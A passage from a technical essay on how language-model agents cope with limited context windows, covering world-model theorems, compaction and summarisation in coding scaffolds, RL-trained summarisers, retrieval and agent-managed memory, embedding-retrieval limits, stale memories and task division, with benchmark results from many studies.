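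The hedging depends partly on how Turner and colleagues measure distortion, because they penalise departures from the optimal policy, not lost reward. Suppose the goal is above the agent 70% of the time and below it 30%. An agent with no information minimises their measure by moving up 70% of the time, which makes its first move correct in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% if it always moved up. Their broader conclusion, that an agent with limited capacity has to give up performance when its tasks require different actions in situations it can't tell apart, depends less on this choice of measure.

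### Agents with many goals

Abstraction discards what a goal doesn't need, so a general agent that may receive almost any goal has less to discard. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this claim. The paper responds to a long dispute about whether intelligent agents need a model of the world. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could come from sensing and acting without any explicit representation.

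Richens and colleagues consider agents that can pursue sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent must achieve every goal of this kind with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that anyone who knows how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most:

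√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a bet. Suppose an agent sends messages over an unreliable connection. Before sending the next ten, it presses button A to bet that at most *k* will arrive, or button B to bet that more than *k* will. The button it presses shows which outcome is more likely. If it presses B when *k* is 0, 1 or 2, and A when *k* is 3 or more, about 30% of messages get through. An agent that places such bets well must have that information in some form, even if nobody designed it to hold a model.

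For an event with probability 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle 51 subgoals must represent the probability to within 0.1, and one that can handle 5,001 must represent it to within 0.01. A high failure rate doesn't remove the requirement, since an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent must still be accurate to within 0.1 if it can handle 101 subgoals. But for an event with probability 0.01, the permitted error at 51 subgoals is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

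The theorem does not apply to agents with short horizons. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal its first action settles, even though we can infer nothing definite about the transition probabilities from its choices. A narrow agent can therefore simplify its model far more than a general one can, as value equivalence also implies.

The original proof assumes that the agent observes its environment completely and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Removing the first matters for language-model agents, which rarely observe everything relevant. Removing the second requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two buttons would achieve at least half the best success rate, yet its choices would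 reveal nothing. Allowing random choices also weakens the guarantee. For a perfect agent, an event with probability one half and goals of 201 subgoals, the permitted error rises from 0.05 to about 0.07. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires, although the number of goals still grows exponentially with their length.

These theorems leave room for abstraction because they concern the states that goals can refer to. If no goal refers to an email's font, and fonts don't affect what happens next, the agent doesn't need to model them. An accurate model can also be small. Chess has far too many positions to list, but its rules fit on a few pages and determine the result of every legal move. No short set of rules determines what other people will write in their emails, so an agent that had to pursue any possible goal in an inbox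 could simplify its model much less.

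## Summarising the history and carrying on

An agent can write a summary after it has seen part of its environment and has some idea of what it still needs, whereas someone usually has to choose an abstraction before the agent starts work. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Pi summarise their work so far when a session gets long.

The case for summarising is that the agent no longer needs most of a long transcript. To fix a bug, an agent may read forty files, run the tests thirty times and abandon two approaches. Once it has corrected the right file, it can reread the correction on disk. It still needs to know its goal, what it has ruled out and what remains to be done, but that may fit on a page. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), written by Pi's developers, compares a good summary to the briefing that one shift gives the next.

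Summaries also limit how much the model reads at each step. Suppose every turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole context. Over 1,000 turns the context grows to 1 million tokens, and the model reads about 500 million in total. If the scaffold summarises whenever the context reaches 100,000 tokens and restarts from 20,000, the model reads about 60 million, and no call exceeds 100,000. Doubling the number of turns would quadruple the total without summaries but only double it with them, so in principle the agent could carry on indefinitely.

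### One compaction, step by step

Compaction starts when the context approaches a set limit. *Compaction*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing framework, gives a default of 90% of the window. Pi normally checks the length after the agent finishes a turn, but it can also compact mid-turn if the model rejects a request as too long.

Pi then keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens of the history unchanged, usually between five and twenty turns, and sends everything earlier to a model in a separate request. The prompt for that request defines the model's role as a summarising assistant, not a coding assistant, and specifies a summary with sections on the goal, the progress and the key decisions. Pi builds the new context from the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the tool descriptions, the summary, the recent turns and the user's next message. The loop then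 resumes, and the context starts growing again.

Developers can also leave the summarising to the company that runs the model. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a service that writes a summary once the input passes a threshold, continues from that summary, and drops everything before it from later requests. OpenAI offers a similar service but returns the compacted history encrypted. Pi stores its summaries as plain text, so a user can read them or continue the session with a different model.

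The next compaction summarises a context that contains the last summary, so a detail from early in a long session has to survive every compaction. If each compaction kept a given detail with 90% probability, independently of the others, the detail would have a 35% chance of surviving ten.

Some scaffolds copy the original request word for word into each new context, while others rely on the summary to preserve it. Copying the first message does not preserve the user's later instructions, which remain verbatim only while they are among the most recent turns.

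Model providers charge less for input that begins with the same text as an earlier request, because they can reuse the stored keys and values. Compaction loses some of this discount. The new summary changes the text near the beginning, so the model has to process the recent turns again even though they haven't changed. Pi requests the summary separately, so it can use a different model to write it. Other scaffolds add the request to the end of the existing conversation, which lets them reuse the stored keys and values but requires the same model.

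### Removing text without rewriting it

A scaffold can also free space by deleting text. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rules that clear old tool results or old reasoning before the input reaches the model. This needs no extra call to write a summary, and it leaves the remaining text in its original words. It suits an agent that can easily reopen a file after its contents have been cleared. Structured eviction deletes larger units, such as an old action together with its result, so that neither stays in the input without the other.

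Deletion cannot combine information as a summary can. Twenty failed tests might together show that the fault is in how a program reads dates. A summary can state that conclusion in a sentence, but a scaffold that only deletes must keep some of the test results or rely on the agent having already written the conclusion down.

In practice, this advantage has often been hard to find. Lindenbauer and colleagues reported in 2025 that masking old observations, which hides past tool outputs from the model, matched summarisation at lower cost. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, obtained a similar result with agents that search for answers to difficult questions. They compared several methods, most of which acted when the context reached 30% of the window. In one, the model itself judged when to summarise. The table gives average accuracy over three benchmarks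 and the cost per question:

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 36.6% ($0.13) | 54.6% ($0.19) | 48.9% ($0.25) |
| Delete everything | 38.2% ($0.03) | 57.5% ($0.04) | 52.1% ($0.09) |
| Keep only the last three turns | 41.2% ($0.04) | 59.6% ($0.06) | 55.4% ($0.10) |
| Summarise at 30% of the window | 41.5% ($0.05) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 54.7% ($0.14) |
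| Summarise when the model judges it useful | 46.4% ($0.07) | 63.9% ($0.08) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

All three agents did better when the scaffold periodically deleted their whole history than when it kept everything. This may be partly because an agent that kept everything had to stop when its context window was full, while one whose history was deleted could go on searching. So if an agent does better with summaries than with its full history, that doesn't show that the summaries preserved anything useful. Keeping only the last three turns is a fairer comparison, and summaries written at a fixed threshold did no better than this.

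### Deciding when to compact

The last row of the table suggests that timing was part of the problem. A fixed threshold doesn't depend on what the agent is doing, so it may trigger a summary halfway through a calculation. If the model has a memory tool, UK AISI's framework reduces this risk by warning the model to save what it needs before the summary.

Developers can also choose when to compact. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* distinguishes compaction at a token threshold from compaction that the developer's program requests. The automatic trigger must be at least 50,000 tokens, but Anthropic notes in a guide for programmers that a program can instead compact at natural boundaries, such as after every few support tickets. This works when the task has boundaries that the programmer knows in advance.

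Li, Zhang and colleagues wanted the model to find those boundaries. At regular intervals, their scaffold adds a question to the end of the context asking whether to compact, with a list of conditions. The model should compact if it has just settled part of the task or is converging on an answer, and continue if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It has to support its decision by quoting evidence from its history. If it chooses to continue, the scaffold removes the question and the reply from the context.

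With this method, accuracy was 4.5 to 4.9 points higher than with summarising at a fixed threshold. It cost about half as much as keeping the full history, but more than the fixed threshold for two of the three models. The models usually chose to compact the context well before it filled 30% of the window.

The written conditions were essential. Without them, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 41.0%, slightly below its score with a fixed threshold. The model's autonomy was limited, because the scaffold determined when to prompt it and people had written the criteria, with one list for mathematics and another for search. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and they acknowledge that the strongest commercial models may not need such a list.

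Their work on competition mathematics shows how much badly timed summaries can reduce accuracy. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, summarise its reasoning twelve times at fixed intervals and recorded whether its answer changed. A wrong answer became correct 1,486 times, but a correct answer became wrong 1,009 times. Accuracy was 41.4%, and would have been 52.9% if the scaffold had skipped every summary at a point where the current answer was correct. No real agent can follow that rule, since it would need to know the correct answer, but the gap indicates how much accuracy could improve with better timing.

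### Training an agent to summarise

The quality of a summary can change the outcome even when the same model does the rest of the work. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had GLM-4.7-Flash repair software while different models wrote its summaries. The model solved 49.0% of the tasks with the worst of three summarisers and 55.5% with the best.

Li, Hou and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train one model to do both jobs. The reward depends on whether the final result is correct, and training makes the model more likely to repeat choices from runs that did better than expected. They did not score the summaries separately because they doubted that a hand-made measure would identify the details that prove useful later. Any reward for a good summary therefore comes only at the end of the task, which may be tens of thousands of tokens later.

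To pass the reward back, training uses a second model, called a critic, that predicts at every token how well the run will turn out. Let δₜ be the change in the prediction from token *t* to the next, or, at the last token, the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. The credit for token *t* is

*A*ₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is slightly below 1, so later surprises count for less.

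Compaction complicates this because it divides a run into segments with separate contexts, which the training program processes independently. The program places the final reward at the end of each segment, so without a correction, an early summary would be credited as if the result followed immediately. Li, Hou and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the credit in each segment by λ^*N*, where *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments. If λ is 0.9999 and the model wrote 20,000 tokens after a summary, the summary gets 13.5% of the credit it would otherwise have received. The correction is approximate because the critic's prediction errors in later segments don't affect the summary's credit.

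After this training, GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4% of 200 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The untrained model solved 59.8% with compaction. Of the 6.6-point gain, 2.7 points came from ordinary reinforcement learning without compaction, 2.0 from practice with compacted histories, and 1.9 from rewarding the summaries. The last 1.9 points could be noise, because scores varied by up to 2.4 points between evaluation runs. The evidence is stronger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where rewarding the summaries raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 21.7% to 26.2% and GLM-4.7-Flash's from 12.4% to 20.2%. The summaries grew longer and more detailed when training rewarded them and shrank when it didn't.

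Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, argue that the final reward is too distant and noisy to train summaries well. So many later actions affect the result that a good summary may come before a failure and a bad one before a success. They add a more direct test, which is whether the agent behaves after compaction as it would have with its original history. The agent continues from the summary, and the training program then works out how likely each of its words would have been if the model had seen the original history instead. The distortion caused by the summary is

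*D* = sum over the agent's later tokens of KL(probabilities given the summary ‖ probabilities given the original history)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose an email agent can delete a message or wait, and with its full history the probability that it deletes the message is 1%. If a summary omits the instruction to wait and the probability rises to 90%, the divergence is about 3.8. If the summary keeps the instruction and the probability is 2%, the divergence is about 0.004. The training program can penalise the first summary without waiting to see how the task ends. It also directly trains the agent's later actions to match what the model would have done with the full history.

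Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a context limit of 32,000 tokens and up to three compactions per task. Their method raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on a search benchmark and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with training on the final reward alone. The search result is less certain, because scores varied by 3.9 points between runs. Penalising the summaries without training the later actions lowered the search score to 56.7%, so the benefit depended on teaching the agent to use summaries as well as write them. The same model trained with a 128,000-token window and no compaction scored higher on both benchmarks, at 63.8% and 55.5%.

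This objective can also conflict with one reason for compacting, which is to remove mistakes that mislead the model. If a long history contains such mistakes, a summary that preserves the model's behaviour will preserve their effect. Jiang and colleagues combine the new signal with the final reward, which should partly counteract this. Their method also assumes that the model can still process the original context during training, so it is best suited to working limits well below the model's real context window.

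### How much compaction disrupts a task

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent can finish a task after compaction. They collected 200 tasks (79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks) that an agent had solved in all three of its runs. They stopped one run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Twelve models then each summarised the history up to that point in about 10% of its length, and the same agent continued from each summary.

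The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 5 wrote the most useful summaries, with a success rate of 68.5%, and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro wrote the least useful, with 46.0%.

These figures probably overstate the harm. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed, and more than 90% of the failures in each kind of task occurred because it ran out of actions. An agent with its full history might sometimes have run out too. Passing the three-run screening doesn't guarantee that the agent will solve a task again, since an agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The compression was also severe for such short histories. The software runs averaged 8,800 tokens, and a summary written a quarter of the way through had to fit in roughly 230 tokens.

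The results also test the claim that an agent's real work is in its files. Chen and colleagues ran the agent without any history or summary, both on the original software and on the partly repaired version. They did the same for web searches, where the agent leaves nothing behind except what it remembers. The table shows the share of tasks finished from each stopping point:

| Task and starting point | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% |
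|---|---|---|---|
| Software, original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Software, partly repaired files, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Software, partly repaired files and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Search, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

For software, the claim holds up well. The files alone were enough for most tasks, and a summary added about 14 points at the two later stopping points but nothing at the first. Search became harder as the run went on, even with a summary, because the agent had gathered more information that existed only in its context. The correct answer was present in 8% of the search summaries, but the agent still failed in 40% of those cases, possibly because it could not tell that the answer was settled.

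To find out what went wrong, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information needed to continue each task, about 28 items on average, and check every summary against the list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. Among failed runs, the agent repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had omitted an important fact. Some summaries presented a guess as an established fact. This error was more common in runs that ended early with a wrong result (56.7%) than in those that ran out of actions (46.0%).

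Skill at summarising one kind of work may not carry over fully to another. Z.AI trained its GLM-5.2 model with CompactionRL, and the model's summaries were about average for software repair (75.0%, against a mean of 74.2%) but well below average for search (32.9%, against 43.2%). Chen and colleagues found that models that did well on software tended to do well on search, but the correlation was 0.62, so many exceptions are possible.

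### The ARC-AGI-3 comparison

A change in how the scaffold handles context can matter more than any of the improvements above. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, for $26,000, and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, for $19,000.

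With the standard harness, the model chooses notes to carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. The 37-point difference is therefore between two ways of carrying information forward, and doesn't measure how compaction compares with keeping the full history. We also can't tell from the two scores how much each of the adapter's features contributed. The same limitation applies to an earlier result in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol after the company turned on both features.

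According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from retaining the conversation. Confirming this would require runs with only one of the two features turned on. Some news coverage, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

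## Storing material outside the context and retrieving it

An agent that carries forward only a summary loses whatever the summary leaves out. With retrieval, an agent keeps the full record in storage and loads only what it needs for the next step, so it can put off deciding what matters until a question comes up.

The argument for retrieval is that storing text takes far fewer resources than processing it. The imaginary inbox of 5,000 emails takes up less than 10 MB on disk, but reading it all takes 2 million tokens of context. If a question depends on 20 emails, loading only those takes 8,000 tokens, or 0.4% of the inbox. The owner's instruction to wait would also stay on disk in its original words, however often the scaffold compacted the context.

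### From index to context

In the standard arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program indexes documents in advance, looks up passages when a question arrives, and adds them to the model's context. It first cuts the documents into chunks of, say, 256 tokens. The program can then index the chunks by their words or by learned vectors, as *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) explains.

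A keyword index lists the chunks that contain each word. The usual scoring formula, BM25, adds more to a chunk's score for a rare word than for a common one, and adds less each time a word is repeated. A search for "boiler invoice" will find an email that contains both words but miss one that mentions only a "heating repair bill".

For a vector index, an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, often about a thousand of them. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so "boiler" and "heating" end up close together. The program converts the query in the same way and scores each chunk by multiplying the two vectors:

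score = *u* · *v* = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*_d *v*_d

The program loads the *k* chunks with the highest scores. It may first pass a longer list of candidates to a reranker, a slower model that can score each chunk's relevance more accurately because it processes the chunk and the query together.

Many current agents run their own series of searches instead of relying on a single lookup. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) describes an agent that runs search commands on a folder of documents, reads the results, and changes its search terms if it finds nothing useful. It might try "boiler", then "heating", then the name of a plumber it has just found. The model thus supplies the synonyms that a keyword index lacks.

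In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) compared vector search with grep, a standard command that finds lines matching a pattern. They tested both methods on 116 questions about long conversations, using Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and their own harness. Grep was generally more accurate, but scores also depended heavily on the harness, even when the conversations were the same.

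### Memory that the agent manages

An agent can also decide what to write to storage. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) compares this to virtual memory, in which an operating system moves data between a computer's small main memory and its larger disk. This lets programs work with more data than main memory holds. In MemGPT, the context window corresponds to main memory, and external databases to the disk.

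MemGPT divides the context into fixed instructions, notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the context is about 70% full, the scaffold warns the model, which can then save important facts to its notes or to an archive. When the context is full, the scaffold compacts the oldest messages, but the originals stay in a database, where the model can search them page by page.

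Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 Turbo answered 35.3% correctly from a summary of those conversations and 93.4% when it could search the full record through MemGPT. This is good evidence that searching the original text can beat relying on a summary. However, each test covered only five conversations of about a dozen messages each. GPT-4 Turbo could have read them in full, since they would total about 3,000 tokens at 50 tokens per message, the average that Packer and colleagues assume elsewhere. The questions also referred explicitly to the earlier conversations, which made it clear that a search was needed.

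MemGPT later became Letta, a platform for building agents. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes several other systems that borrow from operating systems in the same way.

### Sets that no single query can return

The number of dimensions in a vector search limits which items it can return together. Suppose four emails are represented by vectors of two numbers, each of length 1, and lie on a circle at north, east, south and west. A query is also a direction, and the search returns the two emails closest to it. A query pointing north-east returns north and east, but no query returns north and south together, because east or west is always closer to the query than one of them. The search can therefore return only four of the six possible pairs. Moving the emails around the circle doesn't help, because the two closest to any query are always neighbours. With a third number,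 the emails can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and all six pairs become possible.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. Because real scores are noisy, they require every document in the returned set to outscore every other document by at least 2γ. Suppose query *u* returns one set and query *w* a different one. Then some email A must beat some email B by 2γ under *u* and lose to it by 2γ under *w*, which is possible only if *u* and *w* are at least 2γ apart. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only so many queries that far apart. If every set of *k* documents out of *n* is to be reachable, then:

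number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, an inbox of 5,000 emails needs at least 54 dimensions for every set of 20 to be reachable. A million documents need at least 3,296 dimensions for every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, so the bound does not limit retrieval from the inbox. But retrieval in practice needs far more dimensions than the bound requires. For every pair among 100 documents to be reachable, the bound is 4 dimensions, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 even when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers.

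They then built a dataset called LIMIT to test real embedding models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what one person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The answers come from just 46 people, and nearly every pair of them is the answer to some question. The models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results. In a version with only the 46 relevant documents, no model solved the task even when it could return 20 of them.

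The theorem alone doesn't explain this failure, because 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents when Weller and colleagues set the vectors directly. The embedding models had many more dimensions but hadn't learned to use them this way, and training one on similar examples barely helped. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full dataset, but on the small version its score fell by more than 89% when the documents used synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses"), while one embedding model's score fell by 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them in one call with all 46 documents.

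An agent can get around the geometric limit by searching more than once. In the example with four emails, the agent can find north with one query and south with another, but it has to know that it needs both.

### Knowing what to look for

A language model gets no signal when its context lacks a relevant fact, whereas a computer detects when a program needs data that is not in main memory and fetches it from disk. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the result "memory blindness". The agent has no reason to search storage for the fact because nothing in its context indicates that the fact is there.

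Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have a cat and, weeks later, asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, but a search for "lilies" or "centrepiece" won't find the message about the cat. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, built 125 tasks of this kind. They inserted each fact into a long series of conversations and, 38 sessions later, asked a question whose answer depended on it.

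GPT-5-mini answered 84.0% of the questions correctly when the needed fact was in its context. It scored at most 14.4% with any of six memory systems, although these systems let it recall the facts 76% to 100% of the time when asked about them directly. For the indirect questions, the systems brought the needed fact into context at most 12.0% of the time. One system could search up to fifteen times per question but still scored at most 7.2%. To retrieve the fact about the user's cat, it would have had to connect lilies with their effect on cats and then check whether the user had one.

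These scores don't measure how often such cases occur in ordinary use, because Li, Du and colleagues discarded the 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks in which the fact resembled the question. The scoring also doesn't penalise needless warnings. With a simple vector search, the model passed 9.6% of the questions although the search retrieved the fact for only 0.8%, presumably because the model sometimes gave the right warning without having the fact that made it relevant.

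Li, Du and colleagues also tried a much simpler memory, a profile of up to 200 lines that the model updated after each session and saw before every question. The profile scored 68.8%. It works because the model can connect the cat and the lilies once it sees both, but its limited length means the model must again choose what to keep.

An agent can just as easily miss an instruction to wait for approval if the instruction is only in storage, because a request to tidy an inbox doesn't prompt it to search for restrictions. The scaffold could search for restrictions before every deletion or keep them permanently in the context, but someone would first have to anticipate the need.

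### Finding all the evidence

Even when an agent knows what to look for, it may find only part of it. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured this with 2,255 questions about 609 news articles. Each question required two to four facts from different articles. They cut the articles into 6,296 chunks and ran a vector search for each question. The top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. A gap like this is expected. If a question needs three facts and the search has an independent 50% chance of finding each, it will find at least one 87.5% of the time but all three only 12.5% of the time.

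Banerjee and colleagues then had three models answer 50 of the questions. In one condition, the models received the top chunks from the search. In the other, they received every article that contained a needed fact, along with 20 irrelevant articles, for a total of about 58,000 tokens:

| Model | Top 10 chunks | Top 200 chunks | Full articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 76% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 74% | 82% |
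| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 66% | 78% |

The comparison favours the full articles because they always included the evidence, while the search had to find it among all 609 articles. It still shows how much missing evidence can reduce performance. With 200 chunks, the search found every needed fact for 90% of the questions, and the gap shrank to between 8 and 12 points.

A fairer test used questions about scientific papers. Both methods drew on the same eleven papers, and each question identified its paper by an author's name or a few words of the title. All five models scored higher with the full text than with the best retrieval method, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 38 questions were answerable, so the smallest difference amounts to about two questions. Three open-weight models showed the same pattern on a larger set of 200. Cutting papers into chunks seems to have hurt retrieval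 because a paragraph rarely includes the paper's author or title.

The paper's title overstates how well the models read. With every relevant article in context, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave a correct answer and cited all the evidence for only 28% of the news questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 8%. Banerjee and colleagues also tested only single searches. An agent that searched repeatedly could look for the missing facts if it could tell that some were missing.

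### Long context or retrieval

Researchers have argued over these two approaches since context windows began to grow. Zhuowan Li and colleagues compared them in 2024 and found that long contexts were generally more accurate but much more expensive. They proposed choosing between the two based on how difficult the question is. LaRA, a 2025 benchmark summarised in *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), found that across eleven models, long contexts did better on reasoning and comparison, while retrieval made models more reliable at declining questions that the documents could not answer.

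*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compares two ways to give an assistant access to its many past sessions with the same person. One version of GPT-5-mini received the full history. The other used Mem0, a memory framework that extracts short facts from conversations and retrieves up to 20 of them for each question.

| Benchmark | Average history | Retrieved facts | Full history |
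|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 15,966 tokens | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 22,997 tokens | 62.5% | 69.8% |
| LongMemEval | 101,601 tokens | 49.0% | 82.4% |

The full history did best on all three, but this is weaker evidence against retrieval than it seems, because Mem0 discarded much of the detail before any search began. It stored an average of 2,909 tokens of extracted facts for each LongMemEval history. An agent that kept the original conversations and searched them, as MemGPT does, would still have that detail.

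The memory system became cheaper than using the full history after about ten questions. Building it cost about 4.4 cents per conversation, and each question then cost 0.13 cents. With the full history, the first question cost about 2.9 cents and later ones much less, because of a 90% discount on reused text. Without the discount, the memory system would be cheaper from the second question onwards. An assistant that someone consults once a day may not get the discount if the provider no longer has the earlier text ready for reuse.

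An agent can also combine retrieval with a long context by searching a store too large for any context window and loading large portions of what it finds. The results with 200 chunks suggest that with a longer context, retrieval can work even when the search doesn't rank every needed passage near the top.

### Stale and false memories

An agent that keeps everything also keeps facts that are no longer true. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. If an agent has stored both facts, a question about his current team matches them about equally well. In a test on 468 facts that had changed over time, vector search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and keyword search did so 59%.

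Sorting the best matches by date put the current version first for 92.5% of the questions, but this didn't reliably improve the answers. GLM-4.6 rose from 61.1% correct to 67.7%, while a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. The results still included the outdated version and didn't show the dates. When Murshed displayed the year beside each fact, both models scored above 94%.

To isolate the effect of the outdated facts, Murshed compared two memories that returned the same top result for every question. One also returned older versions further down the list, and the other had overwritten them. Without dates, Qwen2.5 14B scored 32.7% when the older versions were returned and 98.3% when they had been overwritten. With dates, it scored 98.3% in both cases.

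Dates are an easy remedy, but they have to be correct, and the memory system has to return them with the facts. The two releases of Mem0 that Murshed tested returned no date showing when a fact was valid. Graphiti, another memory framework, marks facts as outdated, but its default search doesn't use the marks. On a sample of 150 facts, the default search ranked the current version first 34.7% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to use the marks, this rose to 83.3%.

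Overwriting old facts can introduce new errors. The system must recognise that two statements concern the same fact, which is harder when a name appears as "Marcelo Ebrard" in one and just "Ebrard" in the other. One release of Mem0 sometimes labelled an entry as updated but left the old text in place. Murshed also reimplemented ERASE, a method in which a model revises related entries whenever a new fact arrives. When Qwen2.5 14B made the decisions, it deleted facts about people the new statement had not mentioned, and the search results contained no version of 13.3% of the facts tested. An agent can recover from such a mistake if it marks entries as outdated instead of deleting them.

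A fact can also become outdated without any later statement contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. If the user then asks for help planning the week's commute, the assistant should not suggest cycling. Across 400 such scenarios, the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave an acceptable response 55.2% of the time with the conversation history in its context. Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one scenario, the assistant is supposed to infer that a user who finds a bark scorpion in a boot has moved away from Portland, but the user could be on holiday.

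Retrieving the new information often did not prevent a wrong answer. When a question wrongly assumed that the old fact still held, LightMem, the best existing memory framework in the test, retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time. Even then, the model accepted the false assumption in 99.0% of cases. LightMem had seldom corrected its records when the new evidence arrived. It found the old entry among its closest matches 60.5% of the time but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update.

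Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks related memories whenever new information arrives. If the user reports a broken leg, for example, it checks whether the entry about cycling still holds. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But the prototype still scored only 32% to 43% on requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, such as the request for a commute plan. It also has to identify which memories a new fact affects when it stores that fact, before the user makes a request.

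## Dividing the task into parts that fit

Retrieval works when a question depends on only 20 of 5,000 emails, but some questions depend on all of them. Supporters of division hold that when a task is too large for one model call to take in or work out, the scaffold should split it into parts that one call can handle. For example, five calls could each sort 1,000 emails by topic, and a short program could then merge their lists.

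Splitting is harder when the answer depends on how the parts relate. If the owner asks which emails contradict one another, those five calls compare only 20% of the 12.5 million pairs of emails, because the other 80% have their two emails in different parts. The scaffold could instead cut the inbox into ten groups of 500 and give each call a different combination of two groups. Every pair of emails would then appear in at least one call, but the job would take 45 calls instead of 5.

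### Why one pass can fail on a text that fits

Division can also help when the text fits in the context window, because the model may still be unable to do the calculation. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) study function composition, looking up one fact and using the result to look up another. Their prompt lists everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), then asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single attention layer can't answer such questions reliably once the lists are long enough.

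This is because the layer makes all its comparisons at once. When it processes "John", it can give a high weight to the sentence about John's mother, but not to the sentence about Helen's profession, because it doesn't yet have Helen's name. It would have to retrieve everyone's profession in case one of them mattered.

The proof turns this into a game. Faye knows every profession, Grace knows every mother, and Xavier has to answer the question. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace only has to send "Helen", but Faye doesn't know whose profession Xavier needs, so she has to describe the whole list. With *n* people and *n* possible professions, there are *n*^*n* possible lists, and she needs *n* log₂ *n* bits to tell them apart. If she sends fewer, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't always answer correctly for both.

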